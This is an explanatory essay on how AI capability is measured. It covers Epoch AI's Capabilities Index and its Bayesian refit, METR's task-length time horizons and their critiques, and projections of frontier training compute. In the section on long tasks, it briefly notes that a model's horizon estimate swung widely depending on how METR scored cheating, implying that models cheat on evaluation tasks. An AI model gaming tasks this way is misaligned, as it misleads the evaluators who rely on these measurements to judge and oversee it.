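Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes (α). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% as its capability goes from ln 4 / α below the benchmark's difficulty to ln 4 / α above it, a gain of 2.77 / α points. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The last row of the table applies the formula to the current record score.

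| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.7% |

A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with capability separates models well if their capability is close to its difficulty, and is almost useless for separating the rest. Scores mostly rise steeply when a test's items are all about equally hard.

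A single score gives a less precise estimate of a model's ECI where the curve is flatter. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of FrontierMath's Tier 4, in which a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The curve is a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same error in the score produces an error about five times as large in the ECI.

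### The Bayesian version

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. To get error bars, they moved one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse. These error bars show how sensitive the fit is, but they don't represent a probability.

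On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to justify uncertainty estimates better and to compare AI models directly. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, which sets how plausible each value is before seeing the data. It then combines the prior with the data to produce thousands of plausible sets of values, called draws. Each draw contains a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. An AI model's ECI is its average capability over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

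Epoch AI puts flat priors on capability and difficulty, so every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale used for fitting starts out equally plausible. The fit uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute, so a rising trend in the ECI can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

Real scores scatter around the expected score, and the model describes that scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is

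2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level, estimated from the data. With σ_b = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues had required scores on at least four benchmarks, however high or low. Under the new rule, a model with ten scores of 95% and three within that range would not qualify. If a model does qualify, Epoch AI also keeps its scores outside the range.

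The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every value would not change its predictions. Doubling every value and halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every draw, so those two scores have no uncertainty. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to those two.

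The share of draws in which one model scores higher than another gives the probability that it is the better model, if the statistical model is right. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap ignores the errors their scores share. If both models took a test that was harder than the fit suggests, both scores are too low, and these errors partly cancel in the difference between them.

The new version has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9% before fitting the model. Two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026) criticised this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

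If a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and σ_b = 0.1 were the only evidence about a model, changing it to 99% instead of 99.9% would lower the model's ECI by roughly 4 points. An observed score of 99.9% fits best with an expected score of 98.8%, which puts the model 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. An observed score of 99% fits best with an expected score of 97.4%, or 17 points above. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the best models have the most scores near 100%.

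### Current scores

The top two models are Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. For earlier record holders, Epoch AI gives these intervals:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
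| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The intervals are three to five points wide. If the newest models have similar intervals, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is probably real, but a two-point lead could easily be noise. The newest models' intervals may well be wider, because the best models score close to the maximum on so many tests.

Scores also move when Epoch AI refits the index, even for models that haven't changed. Jaeho Lee reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart reported that by 23 October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A week after the switch to the Bayesian version of the index, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 169.

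Older models' scores can change more between versions of the index. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model from 2023, had an ECI of 102 in the early version but has 92 on Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B* page. Both versions use the same anchors, 130 and 150, but the scores of models far from the anchors depend on long chains of links. A chart should therefore take all its scores from the same version.

### Does the index predict anything?

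Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the real ones. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, meaning that in the second group the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation between models. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the comparison shows that one number per model can summarise the data fairly well, but it doesn't show that the number can predict new results.

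Ho and colleagues ran a better test using METR's time horizons. On about 60% of the models METR had measured, they fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85.

Some of that agreement is expected, since both measures rise over time. But scores on single benchmarks also rise over time, and most of them predicted time horizons less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model, which is odd because it is a coding test and METR's tasks are largely software work. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

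On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles for every 0.19 units of capability on the paper's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gave a figure of roughly 5 points when it launched the index.

### The choice of benchmarks

The index reflects only the benchmarks that go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any data. A full item-level analysis would avoid this, but few benchmarks publish results for each question.

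The input scores can also be skewed because developers may report only their best results. To offset this, Epoch AI includes scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish results however they turn out. It also suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer in capability to proprietary ones than they are.

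Wrong answer keys cause another distortion, because the formula assumes that scores keep rising towards 100%. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong on a test with a slope of 0.1, a perfect model could score only 90%, which would place it just 22 points above the test's difficulty. Almost every model scores near zero on very new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

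In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff responded to people who disliked its selection of benchmarks by saying they planned to let users define their own subset. The method works on any collection of benchmarks with enough overlap, and Anthropic has an internal version. A ranking that changes with every reasonable selection isn't worth much, and the method makes this easy to check, though it can't determine which selection is right.

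The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, with weights the company chooses by hand. If a test has a tenth of the weight, scoring ten percentage points higher on it adds one point to the index, whether the test is easy or hard. This makes it easier to see what a point is worth than with the ECI.

A simple average has the drawback of depending on a fixed list of tests. When Artificial Analysis revises its index, as it did in September 2026, old and new scores are on different scales, and it has to run older models on the new tests to compare them. The ECI can add a benchmark without retesting every model, provided enough models have taken both the new benchmark and some of the old ones. The simple average is fine for choosing between current models, but the ECI is better for a record that covers several years.

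### More than one kind of ability

A single number can't show that a model is strong at coding and weak at mathematics. In the early data, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B has an ECI of 104 and Llama 2 13B has an ECI of 105, but on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder scores 66% and Llama 2 scores 34%.

Models from different developers also differ in consistent ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

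Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal components analysis on benchmark scores. This method finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then the combination that explains the most remaining variation. The first component was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models with a high value are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Together the two components explained most of the variation in scores.

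Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 170. The separate indices can help programmers choose a model. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but scored lower on software engineering, with 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

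A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people, because no single capability number can account for their different strengths. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models struggle with the puzzles but do well on the science questions.

A Bayesian fit from August 2026 estimated four abilities for each test-taker, including AI models and groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-ability version did.

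The best models did better than every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they probably did better than the average person but worse than the experts.

The extra detail makes the results less stable. The data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. Fitting the model required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The ability based on older tests is not very informative about current models, because no frontier model had taken the tests that define it most clearly. The current data can probably support no more detail than one general score and a few domain scores.

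### Are the units equal?

According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. A thermometer does, because each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. On a maths test, someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

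The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve. Under that curve, going from 50% to 80% on any one benchmark in the index takes the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 94%. Lewis says other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

A change of variable makes the problem concrete. Define a model's strength as S = 2^(C/5), which doubles with every 5 ECI points, and define T = 2^(D/5) for each benchmark in the same way. The formula then becomes

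expected score = Sᵏ / (Sᵏ + Tᵏ), with k = 5α / ln 2

Every predicted score is the same as before. But the steps from 130 to 150 and from 150 to 170, which are equal on the ECI, are unequal in strength. Strength goes from 1 to 16 to 256, so the second step is 16 times as large as the first. A straight line on the ECI is an exponential curve in strength, and no benchmark score could show which is the true shape of progress.

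Lewis concedes that choosing another standard curve would probably not change the broad picture much. Models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores, so charts of the two look similar. He worries more that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the models of their time. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. If the tests changed when the models did, the tests could account for part of an apparent change in the speed of progress.

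Epoch AI could check this by refitting the index with several different curves and by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If the trend kept its shape, the worry about changing tests would be much weaker. Neither check would show that the index has equal units, because C can be changed to S with any set of benchmarks.

I think Lewis is right about the units, and Epoch AI's claim of linearity is best read as a convention. The index still has a definite meaning in terms of benchmark scores. A 5-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the expected share right divided by the expected share wrong) by 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI, wherever the two models are on the scale. That is enough to rank models and to predict their scores on benchmarks they haven't been run on.

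A claim that AI is improving steadily or exponentially needs to specify the measure. When the ECI launched, METR's time horizon doubled with roughly every 5 ECI points, so strength as defined above grows about in proportion to the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in time horizons, even when the two measures agree closely about the models.

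## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

An ECI score means little to anyone who doesn't know the benchmarks behind it. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. METR predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, which take people from one second to 16 hours. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The shortest tasks, a set called SWAA, make it possible to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

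A task has to be a self-contained piece of work that a program can grade. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, since each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to a reanalysis of the data by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4)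 = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

These people start without any background on the task, so METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would on similar work in their own job. It compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

Each model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

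ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes in minutes. α represents the model's capability, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model has α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes.

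| Human time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 24% |

At 80% success, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.8 − 1.386)/0.6) ≈ 52 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A later model with the same slope and α = 5.4 would have a 50% horizon of 512 minutes, twice the first model's 50% horizon.

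Two coefficients determine the whole curve, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. One of the method's developers at METR points out that a model can get better at hard tasks but end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

A model tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together, so METR gives a family of n related tasks the weight of √n separate ones. It calculates 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and runs. It then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the success curves, so the rising trend isn't built into the method.

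### What the number doesn't mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer steps, since they can often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A model's chance of success at its horizon is 50% on average but varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. Every run ended the same way in 83% of model-task pairs, whereas a curve like METR's would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Six runs on one task are therefore much less informative than single runs on six different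 tasks.

A model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily reliable enough to be given four-hour jobs, or even one-hour jobs. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

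The curve also doesn't show why models fail more often on long tasks. One simple explanation is that every minute of human work a task requires adds the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success would then fall exponentially, as p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32h. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both kinds of curve to mathematical problems and ranked the models very similarly with each. But the two curves can give different 80% horizons. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes, so a constant risk implies an 80% horizon of a little over a minute, while METR's fit gives 37 seconds.

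A mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length could produce that gap even if the risk were constant within each task. Comparing repeated runs on the same task can help separate the two explanations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies five possible sources of bias in that comparison, including errors in the human completion times and removing tasks based on how models performed on them.

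### Version 1.1 and the March correction

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the estimate in January 2026 with 228 tasks, after METR had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31.

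| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets give 95% intervals. METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns and had little room to change. In the second row, annual growth rises from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

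The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The original GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, GPT-5 from 138 to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. A line through only GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released 32 months apart, gives a doubling time of 5.6 months with the old figures and 4.9 with the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this affected the estimates less.

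On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that limits extreme coefficients in a fit. Too strong a penalty flattens the fitted curve, and for a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours in February. After the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and the times humans would need for them were more often guesses.

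### The tasks run out

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in the same update.

To estimate the 50% point well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Suppose a model solves 75% of 16-hour tasks and the test includes nothing longer. The fitted curve reaches 50% at 57 hours if its slope is 0.6, and at 37 hours if its slope is 0.9. The slope comes from shorter tasks, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond 16 hours, where there is no data.

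How METR scores cheating also affects its estimates more when time horizons are long. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and it added them in a new suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the results on 20 November. The update covers public models and concentrates on abilities relevant to AI research. Some of its tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). (Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, which a later section covers.)

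Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

That rate fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. In version 1.1, the doubling time was 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If Astra's was 40 hours when it came out ten months later, the horizon had doubled every 3.4 months. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 figure alone would allow a doubling time of 2.6 to 5.8 months, and the two models' horizons come from different task suites.

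The long-run doubling time in March 2025 was seven months, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which makes the pace look almost unchanged.

Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to estimating task difficulty and collecting human times, which is particularly hard for such long tasks because paying several experts to spend weeks on each one would be extremely expensive. When METR had no proper timings for a task in version 1.1, it had already used expert estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

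An error in task times that grows with task length distorts the trend. If the times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true value for 40-hour tasks, a horizon that seems to grow from 1 hour to 40 has really grown from 1 to 20. That is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be 4.4 months.

Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty for AI from which models solve it, without timing anyone. But converting that difficulty into hours requires knowing how the two are related, and a relationship that holds for one-hour tasks may not hold for month-long tasks.

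The update reports a capability index, which METR calls MCI, alongside the time horizons. Such an index can rank models without using data on how long tasks take humans, and the ECI does this.

### Few tasks, familiar topics

The shortage of long tasks was a problem well before Mythos. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to fail every task that took two to four hours, but that there were only six of these, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each of six unrelated tasks would fail them all 9% of the time. The essay also suggested that Anthropic might have been cautious about training models in cybersecurity. If so, the failures would be weak evidence of how the model handled long tasks in general.

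It also warned that a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar contests, because the paper introducing HCAST describes what each task is about. METR keeps some of the tasks private and runs those only with providers that retain no data. This protects the solutions, but the topics are still public. Version 1.1 increased the number of long tasks, but all 73 new tasks also came from HCAST, so their topics are public too.

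METR acknowledges that a developer can get some of the effect of targeting its suite by training on other tasks that a program can grade. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which may favour certain kinds of work.

Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they have a definite end and don't require knowledge of a company's existing code or discussions with colleagues. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap with real work is enormous. He calculates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest and 41 times as long as Google's suggest. However, he estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's own measurements of the models.

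### Is a longer task always a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one.

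Suppose, in invented units, that each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, rising by only 0.4 units over the whole stretch. An improvement of 0.4 units would then take a model from a horizon of 2 minutes to one of 30, but would take a model that starts at 30 minutes only to 40. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

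Their two models of the data predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

This affects the time labels more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, as in item response theory, without converting it into time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were, because METR's straight line had smoothed over the flat stretch. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how ability rose on these tasks, but labels such as "4 minutes" are unreliable for the models of 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

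Nobody knows whether the relationship stays roughly straight for tasks that take weeks. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little change in ability, and a steep stretch could make steady progress look like a plateau.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a more basic objection. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The example is a good argument against using time to compare arbitrary achievements, but METR makes the weaker claim that time predicts success on average within one kind of work. That is mostly true for its software tasks. Lewis's objection to the ECI's units also applies to time horizons and is harder to answer. The flat stretch is a clear example of equal steps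 on a chart that aren't equal steps in ability.

### How much depends on the human times

METR treats the time a human takes to complete each task as exact, although that figure may be based on two people or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
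| --- | --- |
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Shift all times by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For the last row, if every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

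Failed attempts matter because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It had already warned that its choices about human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. One of those choices was to use the geometric mean of the times, and ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

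ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical professional, and METR would have underestimated both the newest models' horizons and the growth rate. Tom Cunningham of METR has also pointed out that most long tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in guessing their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

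The long-run trend is less sensitive to such errors because it covers a wide range of horizons. GPT-2's horizon might have been half a second or three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes, gives a doubling time of 5.3 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.4 months if it was three. A sixfold error at one end changes the result by only about a fifth. Over a single year, the same error would be larger than the growth being measured.

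### The dispute over 80% horizons

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. (It also disputes the shape of the growth, which the next section covers.) The argument relies on tasks of the same length varying in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task of median difficulty, but some one-hour tasks are far harder. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks could then be well below 90%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it.

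But METR fits its curve to every run, on easy and hard tasks alike, so its result should already be close to that average. The criticism would be right if METR had measured success on typical tasks, but it didn't. For the latest model in the reanalysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on randomly chosen ones, while METR's figure is 42 minutes. It is unclear why the reanalysis gets only 5 minutes, and a gap that large is a good reason to treat any 80% horizon with caution.

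### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software and research tasks. Compared with those tasks, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, where poor perception limited the models. If horizons double every seven months, that gap equals three or four years of progress. The trends in other domains were also roughly exponential.

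The gap was similar for at least one physical task. One METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Within a domain, measured horizons also depend on the choice of people and problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* calculates METR-style horizons for its mathematical problems but treats them as summaries of that benchmark, because the results depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

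The method hardly works in some domains. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time humans needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a later study found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model is about as likely to succeed at a one-minute task as at a one-hour task, its success curve is nearly flat, and a tiny change in its score can move the 50% point by hours.

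Even some programming work doesn't fit the pattern of models succeeding less often at longer tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect how many hours each job takes. OpenAI found that models were no less likely to succeed at expensive jobs than at cheaper ones, and the METR researcher who mentioned this result had no explanation for it.

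## Projecting the trends and detecting acceleration

A projection takes four steps: choosing the series and the years to fit, choosing a curve, carrying the uncertainty into the forecast, and looking for anything that could break the trend. The first step often matters most, as the fits to five OpenAI models showed.

### Three years of training compute

The projection tracks the compute of the largest known training run over time, starting from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026. The earlier estimates of growth at the frontier range from about 3 to 6 times a year, and the table assumes constant growth of 3, 4 or 5 times a year.

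| Growth per year | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | July 2031 |
| 4× | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.0 × 10²⁸ | July 2030 |
| 5× | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | January 2030 |

After one year, the highest projection is 1.7 times the lowest. After three years it is 4.6 times the lowest.

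The starting point is also uncertain. If the Astra estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, every figure in the table has a ninefold range. That range stays the same size, while the gap between projections at different growth rates widens and exceeds ninefold after a little over four years.

Independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The starting point contributes 0.48 orders of magnitude (a factor of three), and three years of growth contribute about 0.33, using an interval of 3× to 5× per year. The combined error is √(0.48² + 0.33²) = 0.58 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.8 in either direction. The 4× projection for September 2029 therefore ranges from about 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This range does not account for the chance that the trend breaks.

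### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looked for physical limits that would break the trend. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power was the most likely limit, followed by chips.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
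| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because a network's layers have to run one after another, and each parameter update has to wait for the previous one. Developers can process more tokens per update, but beyond a certain point this helps little.

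The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips with a peak demand of 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The result is 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24, or about 6 gigawatts.

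So far, training compute is on course for that forecast. To grow from Llama's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030, it has to increase by a factor of 4.1 a year, which implies about 8 × 10²⁶ by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is slightly higher than that.

Chip supply looks less restrictive than it did. Companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in quarterly sales, it will reach about 800 million by the end of 2029. That is about eight times the 100 million that the 2024 analysis assumed for the largest training run.

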